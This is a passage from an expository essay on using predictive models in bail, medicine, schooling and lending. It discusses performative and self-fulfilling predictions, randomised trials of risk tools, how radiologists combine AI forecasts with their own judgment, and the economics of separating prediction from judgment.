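A high risk can also have causes that the available action doesn't address. Wang and colleagues give the example of a student who is likely to leave school because their family is moving to another city. Tutoring would do more for a student who is failing, even if that student's risk of leaving is lower.

There are still reasons to choose people by risk. Many people think the worst-off have the strongest claim to help, even if others would gain more from it. Risk is also much easier to estimate than benefit. Liu and colleagues accept these reasons, but want officials to defend such a choice on moral grounds rather than present it as the efficient one.

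A model trained on past patients may not predict the risk without treatment, because doctors treated many of those patients. Wang and colleagues describe a hospital model that rated people with asthma as lower risk than others because doctors had been sending them to intensive care, where better treatment kept them safer. The prediction was right as long as doctors kept sending them there, but a hospital that used it to send asthma patients home would have removed the reason for their low risk.

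### When a forecast changes the outcome

A forecast can change the outcome it predicts by changing what people do. In a 2020 paper, Perdomo and colleagues called this *performative prediction*. For example, a credit score affects the interest rate on a loan, and the rate affects whether the borrower can repay, whereas a weather forecast has no effect on frost.

Suppose 10% of a bank's borrowers default when the bank charges no extra interest. The bank then adds a surcharge based on predicted risk, and each percentage point of predicted risk raises the true risk by half a point. If the bank predicts $p$, the default rate is

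$$q(p)=0.10+0.5p.$$

The bank trains its first model on loans without a surcharge, and the model predicts that 10% of borrowers will default. With the surcharge, 15% default. The bank retrains the model, which now predicts 15%, and 17.5% default. With further retraining, the predicted and actual rates converge at 20%. Perdomo and colleagues call such a forecast *performatively stable*, meaning that retraining on the outcomes it produces gives the same forecast. It is also calibrated, so the bank would find nothing wrong in its usual checks, even though half of the defaults result from the surcharge.

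The Brier score has a related problem here. The proof that a forecaster does best by stating the true probability assumed that stating it leaves the probability unchanged. In this example, the expected score is

$$(p-q(p))^2+q(p)\big(1-q(p)\big)=0.10+0.3p.$$

The calibrated forecast of 20% scores 0.16. A forecast of 0% scores better, at 0.10, although 10% of borrowers would still default. Perdomo and colleagues call the forecast with the lowest loss, after allowing for its own effects, *performatively optimal*. The term refers only to the score. If each point of predicted risk added 0.9 points to the true risk, a forecast of 100% would make every borrower default and score a perfect 0.

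People also change their behaviour when they know how a model will treat them. Wang and colleagues describe a proposal to allocate donated kidneys by how many extra years each patient would live after a transplant. Patients whose kidneys failed when they were younger would have had a better chance of a transplant, so people with early kidney disease would have had less reason to protect their kidneys. Officials rejected the proposal partly for this reason.

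### Harm that improves the score

In medicine, a forecast can lead doctors to withhold a treatment, and patients may then do badly because they didn't get it. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) gives a hypothetical example about radiotherapy for people with end-stage cancer. To spare patients unnecessary side effects, a hospital decides to treat only those a model expects to live longest. The model predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour is growing. Patients with fast-growing tumours tend to die sooner, so they no longer get radiotherapy. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiation, so the hospital has stopped treating the people it was helping.

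An example with invented numbers shows what happens to the model's score. Suppose there are 100 patients of each kind, and radiotherapy helps only those with fast-growing tumours.

| | Everyone treated | Only slow-growing tumours treated |
|---|---|---|
| Six-month survivors, slow-growing tumours | 60 | 60 |
| Six-month survivors, fast-growing tumours | 40 | 20 |
| Model's ROC area | 0.60 | 0.71 |

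Under the new policy, 20 more people die within six months. Yet a hospital that monitored only the model's ROC area would see an improvement, because the people the model ranked lowest now do even worse.

In this case, a calibration check would reveal a problem. The model, trained on patients who all had radiotherapy, predicts 40% survival for those with fast-growing tumours, but only 20% of these patients now survive. The standard response is to retrain the model on recent data. The new model would be calibrated, predicting 20% survival, but doctors might see that figure as a further reason to withhold treatment.

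Van Amsterdam and colleagues call a model *harmful* if its use makes outcomes worse for some group than before, and *self-fulfilling* if its ROC area stays the same or rises after doctors start using it. For a simple setting with two kinds of patient, they work out what a change in the ROC area means. The answer depends on whom doctors treat under the new policy and what they did earlier:

| New policy | Earlier policy | If the ROC area rises | If it falls |
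|---|---|---|---|
| Treat patients at high risk | Treat nobody | Harm | Benefit |
| Treat patients at high risk | Treat everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Treat patients with a good outlook | Treat nobody | Benefit | Harm |
| Treat patients with a good outlook | Treat everyone | Harm | Benefit |

Suppose doctors start giving a drug to people with a high predicted risk of a heart attack. If the drug works, those people have fewer heart attacks and their risk moves closer to everyone else's, so the model ranks patients less well. A hospital that withdrew the model because its ranking got worse would be ending a policy that prevented heart attacks.

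They also prove that, in this setting, a model that is well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it is useless for their decisions. If acting on its forecasts had changed anyone's risk, they would no longer match the outcomes.

These results assume that doctors previously treated everyone or nobody and that the mix of patients stays the same. Real hospitals don't fit these assumptions so neatly, so the table can't serve as a general test for harm. But van Amsterdam and colleagues simulated ordinary treatment effects and still found harmful policies that raised the ROC area by more than 0.1. They also point to a real practice with the same structure. Doctors use prognostic scores for small cell lung cancer to avoid overtreating patients with a poor outlook, assuming that treatment would be futile.

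### The case against predictive optimisation

Wang and colleagues argue that such failures are typical of *predictive optimization*, their term for systems that use machine learning to predict a person's future and make a decision about that person based on the prediction. The term covers bail scores and many hiring tools, but not traffic forecasts or software that applies a written rule about who qualifies for welfare.

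"Against Predictive Optimization" examines eight especially consequential systems, chosen from 47 possible examples found in a review of 387 reports, articles and web pages. The eight include COMPAS, a risk tool used in American courts, and the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which helps decide which families to investigate for child maltreatment. The paper assesses each system for seven shortcomings: the gap between predicting and intervening, a mismatch between what the system predicts and what matters, unrepresentative data, outcomes too unpredictable to forecast accurately, unequal errors between groups, the difficulty of contesting a decision, and people gaming the system.

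The Allegheny tool has several of these problems. It predicts, among other things, whether officials will place a child in foster care within two years. A high score leads to closer scrutiny of the family, which makes removal more likely. A family can score high because of poverty or because of abuse, but only abuse is a reason to take the child away. A software fault also gave some families wrong scores, which they had no way to discover or correct.

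Wang and colleagues report concrete or partial evidence of a problem for all 56 combinations of system and shortcoming. They say critics currently have to prove harm one system at a time, and conclude that we should instead presume such systems illegitimate until their developers show otherwise. They offer 27 questions for developers to answer.

The table of 56 is less decisive than it looks, because "partial" evidence includes findings about related systems and the researchers' own reasoning. The table also records whether a problem exists but not how large it is. A court choosing between a model and its judges needs to know the size of the problem, because judges also make errors that are hard to contest. Wang and colleagues discuss alternatives, such as simple published categories and lotteries among qualified applicants, but the table doesn't compare the eight systems with them.

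Wang and colleagues' demand that developers bear the burden of proof doesn't depend on that comparison. A developer usually has the data, chose the target and profits from the sale, while a defendant or a family often can't see the model. Wang and colleagues also want the burden to vary with the stakes, so they would ask much less of a travel agency that predicts who might want a holiday.

### Problems that prediction can solve

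Wang and colleagues say they found no real problem in which causal modelling was unnecessary for choosing the best intervention. That claim seems too strong, because bail comes close to the umbrella case, at least for the choice between jail and release. A defendant in jail can't stay away from court, so detention removes the whole risk of a missed date, as the grower's protection removed the whole risk of frost damage. Jail therefore prevents the most missed dates for the defendant with the highest risk.

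They reasonably answer that jail and release aren't the only options, citing a study by Fishbane and colleagues in which simple reminders reduced missed court dates. A model that ranks defendants by risk doesn't predict whose attendance a reminder would improve, and a court that thinks of missed dates as a prediction problem may never try one. So bail is purely a prediction problem only after someone has decided which actions to consider.

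Liu and colleagues describe a less drastic example from Los Angeles County, where researchers predict which people are about to become homeless so that outreach workers can offer them a substantial sum of money. If the money prevents homelessness for nearly everyone who would otherwise lose their home, differences in benefit hardly matter and a risk forecast is enough. Whether the payment works as well as its supporters hope is a causal question, but if a trial shows that it does, the programme can use ordinary predictions to choose each new group of people.

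Wang and colleagues also object that the joint-replacement policy would be wrong for 80% of the patients whose surgery it delayed, because they wouldn't have died within the year. They are judging the decisions by their outcomes, but whether a 20% risk of death justifies a delay depends on the payoffs. Their objection about unequal benefits is stronger, though they accept that it applies less to a policy that affects only the riskiest 1%.

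Wrong targets can be easier to fix than wrong assumptions about benefit. After the health-cost study, Obermeyer and colleagues wrote that "label biases are fixable", according to HealthExec. Their case supports this, since the new version used data that the manufacturer could already obtain and needed no new theory of illness. It offers less support for fixing targets such as crime, where no one has the correct record to train on.

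### Testing the whole intervention

Liu and colleagues propose a broader evaluation of prediction systems in courts, hospitals, schools and social services. They treat introducing a model as a change in policy, so they mainly ask how people's lives turn out compared with what would have happened without the model. Predictive accuracy is only part of the answer.

Before anyone trains a model, an organisation should decide what it wants to improve, which actions it can take and how those actions might affect the outcome. It can then choose whether to predict risk, predict the outcome under each action, or estimate the benefit directly. Liu and colleagues warn against starting with whatever outcome is in the data and going ahead because a model predicts it well.

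A predictive system should be compared with what the organisation would do without it, which is rarely nothing. Johnson and Zhang call this the "bureaucratic counterfactual". For bail it might be judges deciding alone, and for housing vouchers it might be a list of priority groups. The system should also be compared with a simple formula. Perdomo and colleagues found in 2023 that information about schools and districts could direct help to potential dropouts as effectively as individual risk scores did in Wisconsin.

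Before-and-after figures can be misleading because organisations often change several things at once. New Jersey began giving its judges an algorithmic risk assessment in 2017 as part of a bail reform, and Liu and colleagues report that pretrial detention has since fallen by 67%. They warn that it is hard to separate the effects of such tools from those of wider reforms to prosecution.

Randomised trials deal with this better. In a six-year trial at Georgia State University, an advising programme that used student data raised the graduation rate by 7 percentage points. This is good evidence that the whole programme worked, but the advising might have helped just as much if staff had chosen students by a simple rule. A third group, advised using such a rule, would show how much the predictions added.

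Such trials are slow, and their results may not apply after the programme or the population changes. The results can also be hard to interpret if places are limited, because giving one student a place may mean denying one to another. According to theoretical work by Perdomo that Liu and colleagues cite, adding places to a programme with very few may do more good than choosing people more accurately.

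A trial that finds no improvement also doesn't show why. The model may have picked students who couldn't benefit, the advisers may have ignored its predictions, or the advising itself may not work. To tell these explanations apart, the university would need to record what the model predicted for each student, what the advisers then did, and whether the student graduated.

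## Do people decide better when they are given a prediction?

Most of the studies so far compare people with a model, as if the model would replace them. In courts and hospitals, a person more often sees the model's output and then decides. An evaluation should therefore compare the person alone, the person with the prediction, and the model alone.

How well a person and an algorithm perform separately is a poor guide to how well they will perform together. Suppose a judge gets 30 of 100 cases wrong and an algorithm gets 25 wrong, including 10 that the judge also gets wrong. If there are only two possible actions, they disagree in the 35 cases that just one of them gets wrong. A judge who sees the algorithm's output could then make anywhere from 10 errors, by settling every disagreement correctly, to 45, by settling them all wrongly.

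### A randomised trial in Dane County

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) compares all three systems using a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. At a first hearing after an arrest, a judge there chooses between a signature bond, which requires no deposit, and cash bail, which does. This choice doesn't fully determine who goes free. Some people pay the bail, and some with a signature bond stay in jail because another authority, such as an immigration agency, has asked the jail to hold them.

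The trial tested the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which scores people on their age and criminal history but not their race or gender. It gives one score from 1 to 6 for the risk of missing court, another for the risk of a new crime, and a yes-or-no flag for violent crime. A fixed formula then combines these with other information, such as the county's resources, to recommend a signature bond or cash bail. The judge received this recommendation as well as the predictions.

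The same judge saw the PSA's output in about half the cases, chosen at random, and decided the others without it. The published analysis covers 1,891 first arrests, and its main outcome is new crimes, which occurred in 25% of the cases. The data are interim and come from about 40% of the cases enrolled in the trial. Ben-Michael and colleagues present the results as an illustration of their method rather than the trial's final findings.

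### How the missing outcomes cancel out

A judge can err by releasing someone who then commits a crime, or by imposing cash bail on someone who would not have committed one if released. The court sees only the first kind of error. This is the selective-labels problem again, so we can't measure the judge's error rate, but we can still measure how much the tool changes it.

Suppose the results per 100 people were as follows:

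| | Judge without the tool | Judge with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Released and committed a crime | 15 | 12 |
| Released and committed no crime | 60 | 63 |
| Given cash bail | 25 | 25 |

Let $N$ be the number of people per 100 who would commit no crime if released. Nobody knows $N$, but random assignment makes it the same in both groups, apart from chance. Without the tool, the judge released 60 of these people, so the other $N-60$ got cash bail needlessly. With the tool, that number was $N-63$. Adding the wrongful releases gives

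$$\text{errors without the tool}=15+(N-60)=N-45,$$
$$\text{errors with the tool}=12+(N-63)=N-51.$$

The tool prevented 6 errors, whatever $N$ is, but the judge's error rate without the tool remains very uncertain. In this example, $N$ could be anywhere from 63 to 85, so the judge could have been wrong in 18 to 40 cases.

The general version also allows one error to be worse than the other. Let $W$ be the share of all people who were released and committed a crime, and $S$ the share who were released and didn't. Use the subscript 1 for cases with the tool and 0 for cases without it. If needless bail is $\ell$ times as bad as a wrongful release, the tool changes the average loss by

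$$(W_1-W_0)-\ell\,(S_1-S_0).$$

The second term has a minus sign because releasing one more harmless person means one fewer person is given needless bail. The court observes everything in the formula except $\ell$, which depends on the payoffs. Setting $\ell=1$ gives the change in the *misclassification rate*, the share of decisions that are wrong.

This method doesn't require lenient judges or an extrapolation, and the judge can have any amount of private information. But it does need an exclusion restriction, which means that the tool may affect a person's behaviour only through the judge's decision. That would fail if judges told people their scores and this changed how they behaved. The method also assumes that seeing the tool in one case doesn't affect the judge's decisions in later ones. If the judge learned something from the PSA and applied it to cases without it, the two groups would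 look too similar. The researchers used only first arrests to make this less likely.

The definition of an error is also limited because it depends only on what a person would do if released on a signature bond. Cash bail counts as correct for someone who would commit a crime after such a release, even if that person pays the deposit and commits the crime anyway. Ben-Michael and colleagues acknowledge that the right decision may depend on what would happen under both options, but studying that requires stronger assumptions.

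### More agreement, but no clear improvement

The judge agreed with the PSA more often after seeing it. The counts in a preprint of the same paper, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), show where the change came from:

| | Without the PSA (943 cases) | With the PSA (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Judge agreed with the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Judge chose a signature bond, PSA recommended cash bail | 20.7% | 17.1% |
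| Judge chose cash bail, PSA recommended a signature bond | 9.4% | 7.4% |
| Judge imposed cash bail, all cases | 25.2% | 25.6% |

Agreement rose by 5.6 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.0. Overall use of cash bail barely changed, so the PSA seems to have affected who got cash bail more than how many people did.

Ben-Michael and colleagues found no statistically significant change in the judge's misclassification rate or in either kind of error, overall or separately among men, women, white people and non-white people. They also found no sign that the judge got better at knowing when to override the PSA.

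The paper describes these estimates as relatively precise, but the trial could easily have missed a small benefit. If the PSA only moved the judge towards its recommendation, never away from it, it changed about 5.6% of decisions. Even if all of those changes corrected errors, the misclassification rate would have fallen by only 5.6 points. A rough calculation from the number of cases gives a 95% margin of error of about plus or minus 7 points, before any adjustment for differences between cases. The interim data are therefore good evidence that the PSA changed few decisions, but weak evidence about whether those changes were improvements.

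### Would the tool have done better alone?

The PSA never decided a case by itself in the trial, but its recommendation is available for every case. Its errors can differ from the judge's only where the two disagree. In the cases where the judge did not see the PSA's recommendation, the judge gave signature bonds to 195 people for whom the PSA recommended cash bail, and cash bail to 89 people for whom it recommended a signature bond.

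The court knows which of the 195 committed a crime. Suppose, to illustrate, that 60 did and 135 didn't. Following the PSA would have meant needless bail for those 135. It would also have spared some of the 89, perhaps all of them, from needless bail, so at least 46 more people would have had needless bail than under the judge. The total number of errors is much less certain, because we don't know how many of the 89 would have committed crimes. It could be anywhere from 14 lower to 164 higher than under the judge.

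Ben-Michael and colleagues calculate limits of this kind from the real outcomes and narrow them by combining the two randomised groups. They find that the PSA alone would have caused substantially more needless bail than the judge, with no clear difference in wrongful releases. The judge does better overall if needless bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as a wrongful release. A ratio of 1.78 means imposing bail only when the risk is above 64%. Below that ratio the comparison is inconclusive. They tested ratios from 0.01 to 100 and found none at which the data favoured the PSA.

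The paper's conclusion that the PSA alone is less accurate rests mainly on cases where the PSA recommended bail needlessly. If the two errors are equally bad, the result for new crimes is unclear overall, though the PSA did significantly worse for non-white people. The preprint also reports that the PSA had significantly higher misclassification rates for missed court dates and violent crime.

Part of the difference may come from the threshold rather than the predictions. The PSA recommended cash bail in 36% of all cases, while the judge deciding alone imposed it in 25%. A lower threshold leads to more needless bail even when the predictions are just as good. Angelova and colleagues removed the difference in thresholds by comparing each judge with an algorithm at the same release rate, and most judges did worse than the algorithm. The Dane County comparison uses the PSA's recommendations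 as issued, so both findings could be right. A county could keep the PSA's scores and raise the threshold for recommending cash bail.

The researchers also gave the PSA's inputs to Llama 3, an open-source language model, and prompted it to choose between release and cash bail. Its decisions would also have caused substantially more needless bail than the judge's in every group examined, with generally no significant difference in wrongful releases. The test used one older model, one prompt and a short list of facts, so it provides little evidence about what newer models could do with the full case file.

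The best rule they found for combining the judge with the PSA would show the PSA's output only when the scores for missing court and new crime were fairly high and the violence flag was on. Compared with never showing it, this would reduce the misclassification rate by about 1 percentage point.

The trial recorded the PSA's output, the judge's decision and what released people did, but not how risky the judge thought each person was. If the judge disregarded a high score, we can't tell whether they doubted it or accepted it and still thought bail was too harsh.

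### Radiologists who stated their probabilities

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that recorded radiologists' predictions separately from their decisions. In it, 227 radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical images, read chest X-rays from 324 past patients. For each possible condition, they used a slider to state the probability that the patient had it. Unless they had ruled the condition out, they then said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up.

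The researchers sometimes showed radiologists only the X-ray. At other times they added the patient's clinical history, predictions from an AI model, or both. The model, CheXpert, was trained on about 224,000 chest X-rays and used only the X-ray, so the history gave the radiologists information that the model lacked. Before starting, the radiologists saw 50 examples of the model's output and had to correctly answer questions about the instructions.

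Some participants could win a $120 bonus, and their chance of winning depended on their average squared error. As with the Brier score, their best strategy was to state what they believed.

To study how radiologists changed their minds, the researchers needed each radiologist to assess the same patients with and without the AI. One group read each case under all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings to make them less likely to remember it. Another group read cases first without the AI and then with it. The two-week break seems to have worked, because the first group's answers moved towards the AI's prediction when it was on the screen, but not when they had only seen it in an earlier session.

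The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Yet giving them its predictions did not improve their accuracy on average, while giving them the clinical history did. The radiologists did take the predictions into account, since their stated probabilities moved towards them. The predictions made them more accurate when the AI was very confident, and less accurate when it was uncertain. They also helped when the radiologists themselves were unsure, but made them less accurate when they were confident.

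A rational user with correct beliefs can't do worse on average with more information. The radiologists must therefore have been combining the AI's predictions with their own views incorrectly, and Agarwal and colleagues used the recorded probabilities to study how.

### Two mistakes in using a forecast

The calculation is easiest with odds. A probability of 20% means odds of 1 to 4. If the evidence is four times as likely when the patient is ill as when the patient is well, it multiplies the odds by 4, giving odds of 1 to 1, or a probability of 50%.

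Agarwal and colleagues describe a radiologist's updated belief as

$$\log(\text{new odds})=d\,\log(\text{own odds})+b\,\log(\text{strength of the AI's evidence}).$$

A rational user sets both $b$ and $d$ to 1, and measures the AI's evidence by what it adds to what they already know. The researchers found that the radiologists gave the AI too little weight relative to their own view ($b<d$), which the paper calls *automation neglect*. The radiologists also counted some of the evidence twice, because they treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading although both came from the same X-ray. The paper calls this *signal dependence neglect*.

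In an invented example, a radiologist's own estimate is 20% for each of two patients, and the AI's output would multiply the odds by 4 in both cases if it were independent evidence. For the first patient, the AI has only picked up the same faint shadow that the radiologist noticed, but for the second it has found something the radiologist missed.

| | Same shadow | Something new |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist's own estimate | 20% | 20% |
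| Correct estimate after seeing the AI | 20% | 50% |
| Estimate if the radiologist treats the AI as independent | 50% | 50% |
| Estimate if the radiologist also gives it half weight ($b=0.5$, $d=1$) | 33% | 33% |

A radiologist who makes both mistakes estimates 33% for each patient, which is too high for the first and too low for the second. If the threshold for follow-up is 25%, the AI causes an unnecessary follow-up for the first patient. If the threshold is 40%, the second patient misses a follow-up that the AI's evidence would justify, but would also have missed it without the AI.

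Agarwal and colleagues show that if radiologists' only mistake were giving the AI too little weight, its predictions would still help, though less than they could. Double counting, however, can make a radiologist worse off than with no AI. Telling radiologists to trust the AI more would correct the underweighting but could make double counting more harmful, as the 50% estimate for the first patient shows.

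The researchers used the radiologist's own estimate, the AI's prediction and the diagnosis to estimate the correct probability in each case. They then compared that probability with the one the radiologist gave after seeing the AI's prediction.

They then asked who should handle each case, weighing accuracy against the cost of a radiologist's time. Given how the radiologists actually used the AI, the best arrangement gives most cases to either a radiologist alone or the AI alone, and few to a radiologist assisted by the AI. If radiologists correctly combined the AI's predictions with their own information, the best arrangement would give many more cases to radiologists assisted by the AI.

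The researchers measured accuracy against the judgment of five experienced chest specialists, because many chest conditions have no definitive test. They asked each specialist for probabilities and counted a condition as present if the average was above 50%. A radiologist who noticed something the specialists overlooked would therefore score badly. The researchers got similar results with other versions of this standard. The approach also avoids selective labels, because the specialists assessed every patient, whatever the original doctors had decided.

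### Two years with an AI system

The participants in the experiment had little time to learn when the AI was reliable. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists at work, across more than 100,000 scans, as a hospital system gradually introduced an AI that detects pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs.

Radiologists agreed with the AI in 84% of the cases where it flagged a clot and 97% of those where it didn't. At first they rejected 30% of the clots it flagged, but by the second year only 12%. Some radiologists rejected half of the clots it flagged, while others accepted nearly all of them.

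The rejection rate could have fallen because radiologists learned to recognise when the AI was right, or because they stopped checking it carefully. Agreement rates alone can't distinguish these explanations. Recording each radiologist's estimate before they see the AI's finding would help, provided someone also established which patients had clots.

The number of scans rose by 16% and the monthly workload per radiologist nearly doubled, but the speed of diagnosis and patient mortality didn't change. The researchers take this as a sign that the AI improved workflow without harming patients. The hospital system introduced the AI in stages rather than at random, so other changes may have contributed. Mortality could also stay the same even if diagnoses became somewhat better or worse. The study suggests that radiologists can handle more work with an AI, but it doesn't show that they diagnose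 more accurately.

### When a rational user draws the wrong lesson

The radiologists made reasoning mistakes, so better training might help them. *2-Step Agent* (Nyberg, Tugnoli and colleagues, 2026) shows that a calibrated prediction can also harm someone who reasons perfectly but starts with one wrong belief.

Their model concerns predictions of outcomes that treatment can change. Suppose an AI system predicts that a cancer patient has two months to live. If the system learned from patients who had little treatment, a doctor might conclude that heavy treatment could help. If it learned from patients who had the heaviest treatment, the same prediction suggests that more treatment would be useless and that the doctor should focus on comfort. A doctor who sees only the prediction can't know which conclusion is right.

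In the *2-Step Agent* model, the user first uses the prediction to update their beliefs about the patients the system learned from, including how well treatment worked for them. The user then uses these updated beliefs to decide how to treat the new patient.

The paper gives a small example in which this goes wrong. A patient's outcome, on a scale where higher is better, is

$$Y=X+E\,A+\text{noise},$$

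where $X$ is the patient's initial health, $A$ is the dose above or below some standard level, and $E$ is the effect of each extra unit. In truth, $E=1$, and past patients received one extra unit on average. A system that knows only $X$ therefore predicts $X+1$, and this prediction is perfectly calibrated for past patients.

A new patient has $X=1$, so the system predicts an outcome of 2. The doctor can give the standard dose or one extra unit, and will give the extra unit if its expected benefit is more than 0.5. Before seeing the prediction, the doctor expects a benefit of 1 but isn't sure. The doctor is also wrongly certain that past patients received one unit *less* than the standard dose. The doctor therefore takes the prediction to mean that patients like this one did better than expected on a reduced dose, and concludes that the drug is harmful.

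| | Believed effect of an extra unit | Choice | Expected outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| No prediction | +1 | Extra unit | 2 |
| Prediction, wrong belief about past doses | −1 | Standard dose | 1 |
| Prediction, correct belief about past doses | +1 | Extra unit | 2 |

The prediction is already right, so better calibration wouldn't help. The predictions would be exactly the same if the drug were harmful and past patients had received less of it. The earlier results on when users can safely act on a calibrated forecast don't apply here, because they concern outcomes that the action doesn't change. The doctor in this example needs to know what doses past patients received, which the system's developer could state in its documentation.

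Nyberg and colleagues also ran simulations in which a doctor chooses between two doses of chemotherapy. When the doctor's only error was about how well the treatment worked, the prediction corrected that error and led to better outcomes. When the doctor had wrong beliefs about past treatment, the prediction sometimes led to worse outcomes than having no prediction. Wrong beliefs about the typical outcome had to be extreme before they changed any decisions.

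The paper contains no data from real users, and its small example depends on the doctor being completely certain of a false belief about past doses. A doctor with some doubt would also consider that the doses might have been higher than expected, and might not conclude that the drug was harmful. The simulations use a simple linear world and a user who sees only one prediction. They show that this kind of harm is possible, but not how common it is. Nyberg and colleagues suggest asking future users what they believe about the training data and simulating their decisions before introducing a system, but this would first require checking that real users reason roughly as they do in the model.

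### When the output names an action

All of these mechanisms work through what people believe. The increase in lenient bail decisions that Albright found in Kentucky may instead have come from a change in the consequences a judge faces for being wrong. Judges there already had predictions of whether defendants would miss court or be rearrested. In June 2011 the state added a recommendation not to set money bail for defendants with low or moderate predicted risk, but didn't change how the risk was calculated.

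If judges already knew the prediction and cared only about the risk, the recommendation shouldn't have affected them, but they might also have worried about blame. Suppose a judge counts a needless detention as a loss of 1, and the release of someone who then commits a crime as a loss of 2, partly because of the criticism that would follow. This judge detains people whose risk is above $1/(1+2)$, or about 33%. If a recommendation to release shifts enough blame away from the judge to reduce the second loss to 1, the threshold rises to 50%. The judge now releases a defendant with a 40% risk, although the judge's estimate of that risk hasn't changed.

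Albright compared low- and moderate-risk cases, which received the new recommendation, with high-risk cases, which didn't. Decisions not to set money bail rose by 50% for the first group relative to the second. For cases just below the high-risk cut-off, the increase was about 40% relative to cases just above it.

These figures may overstate the effect of the recommendation, because the new policy also required judges to consider the predictions, which some of them might have been ignoring. To estimate how often this happened, Albright looked at the boundary between low and moderate risk, where the risk label changes but the recommendation doesn't. Albright inferred from the change in judges' decisions at this boundary after the policy that they had already been using the labels in about 80% of cases. Adjusting for the remaining cases gives the increase of 30% to 40% in marginal cases mentioned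 earlier.

Albright also found that when judges were required to consider the prediction, decisions not to set money bail rose by about 15 percentage points for people charged with minor offences who had no recorded risk factors. Judges hardly need an algorithm to see that these people are low risk, so the rise is good evidence that the recommendation did more than inform judges about risk.

The result is weaker evidence for Albright's suggestion that judges followed the recommendation out of concern about blame. They may also have followed it because it was the easiest option, or because they thought it showed what the state wanted. Any of these reasons would change judges' decisions without changing their beliefs about the defendant.

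In Dane County, the judge saw the PSA's scores and its recommendation together, so the rise in agreement could have come from a change in the judge's estimates of risk, the protection a recommendation offers, or both. A third randomised group, in which the judge saw only the scores, would show how much the recommendation added.

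## What is lost when one system both predicts and decides?

The judge in Dane County received risk scores along with each recommendation, so researchers could check the scores even if they disagreed with the recommendation. A language model, a program that learns from large amounts of text to produce more text, may give no score. If a grower asks one whether to protect the crop tonight, it can just answer "yes". Language models now give advice as assistants and carry out tasks as agents, and neither role requires them to state a probability or a payoff.

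### Why divide the work?

Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019), in *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity*, give an economic argument for treating prediction and judgment as different jobs. In their model, decision-makers have to spend time working out their payoffs, which economists usually assume they already know. For example, a bank that can't tell whether a card payment is fraudulent has to work out how much it would lose by refusing an honest customer.

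The decision-maker chooses between a safe action with a known payoff and a risky one that may be better or worse. They learn the state of the world from a prediction, and use judgment to determine what the risky action would be worth in a given state.

Suppose a doctor can give a patient the usual treatment, worth 60, or operate. The patient has one of two equally likely diseases. For each disease, there is a 50% chance that the operation would be worth 100 to this patient and a 50% chance that it would be worth nothing. The doctor can find out which only by discussing with the patient what the results would mean. If those discussions cost nothing, the average payoffs are:

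| | No diagnosis | Perfect diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| No judgment | 60 | 60 |
| Free judgment | 70 | 80 |

A diagnosis alone is useless, because the operation is worth 50 on average for either disease. Judgment alone helps only when the operation would be worth 100 for both diseases, which happens a quarter of the time. With both a diagnosis and judgment, the doctor operates whenever the operation would be worth 100 for the disease the patient has, which is half the time.

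Judgment isn't free, however. Suppose each period of thought settles the question with probability $\lambda$, and a payoff that comes one period later is worth only $\delta$ times as much. The delay then multiplies the average payoff by

$$\hat\lambda=\frac{\lambda}{1-(1-\lambda)\delta}.$$

Agrawal and colleagues treat this number as the quality of judgment, with 1 meaning an immediate answer. If the doctor always uses the best available strategy, the payoffs are:

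| Quality of judgment | Payoff without a diagnosis | Payoff with a diagnosis | Value of the diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| 0.80 | 60 | 64 | 4 |
| 0.90 | 60.75 | 72 | 11.25 |
| 0.95 | 64.6 | 76 | 11.4 |
| 1.00 | 70 | 80 | 10 |

The value of a diagnosis peaks when the quality of judgment is about 0.94. Below that, prediction and judgment are *complements*, so having a diagnosis makes better judgment more valuable. Above it they are *substitutes*, and a diagnosis makes better judgment less valuable. A doctor with very good judgment and no diagnosis will think through both diseases, so faster judgment helps with both. With a diagnosis, the doctor has only one disease to think through, so faster judgment helps less. The paper's summary is that the two are complements as long as judgment isn't too difficult. That fits the low end of the table, where judgment is too slow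 to be worth using, but leaves out the substitution at the high end.

In the model, a firm can automate a machine's action for common situations because someone has already worked out the payoffs. It can also program a safe default for situations that the machine can't tell apart. People handle the situations that the machine can predict but whose payoffs nobody has worked out in advance. An automated system still depends on judgment that someone exercised earlier.

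Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2018), in *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, find that people will delegate some decisions to machines even when human input would improve them. If, for example, a person's attention would improve a decision by 2 but take time worth 5, delegating is better overall, though the decision itself is worse. Someone who evaluated the decision without counting that time would call delegating a mistake.

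Once a machine makes the predictions, a different person can make the judgments. London taxi drivers used to study for three years to learn the city's streets. In the Technology Policy Institute interview *The Economics of AI* (2024), Agrawal notes that a navigation app now predicts the best route for anyone. He says 3 to 4 million people drive for Uber, compared with about 200,000 professional taxi and limousine drivers before it. Agrawal and colleagues also ask whether a radiologist is the best person to weigh the downsides of a biopsy if a machine reads the scan. The patient's doctor might know more about what each result would mean for them.

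When a language model recommends a biopsy, the recommendation in effect makes a tradeoff between a missed cancer and a needless procedure, whether or not anyone chose how much each should count. Agrawal also says in the interview that "only people have judgment", which is reasonable as a view about whose values should count but not as a description of what such a model does.

### Can scientists leave the decision to others?

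Philosophers of science argued about the same division in the 1950s. Richard Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, held that scientists can't avoid judging how bad a mistake would be. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so to accept one, a scientist must decide that the evidence is strong enough. We should demand stronger evidence to accept that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than to accept that belt buckles have no defects.

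Richard Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, argued that scientists don't need to accept or reject hypotheses. One hypothesis can matter to many decisions with different consequences, so no single standard of acceptance suits them all. Scientists can report a probability and leave the decisions to others.

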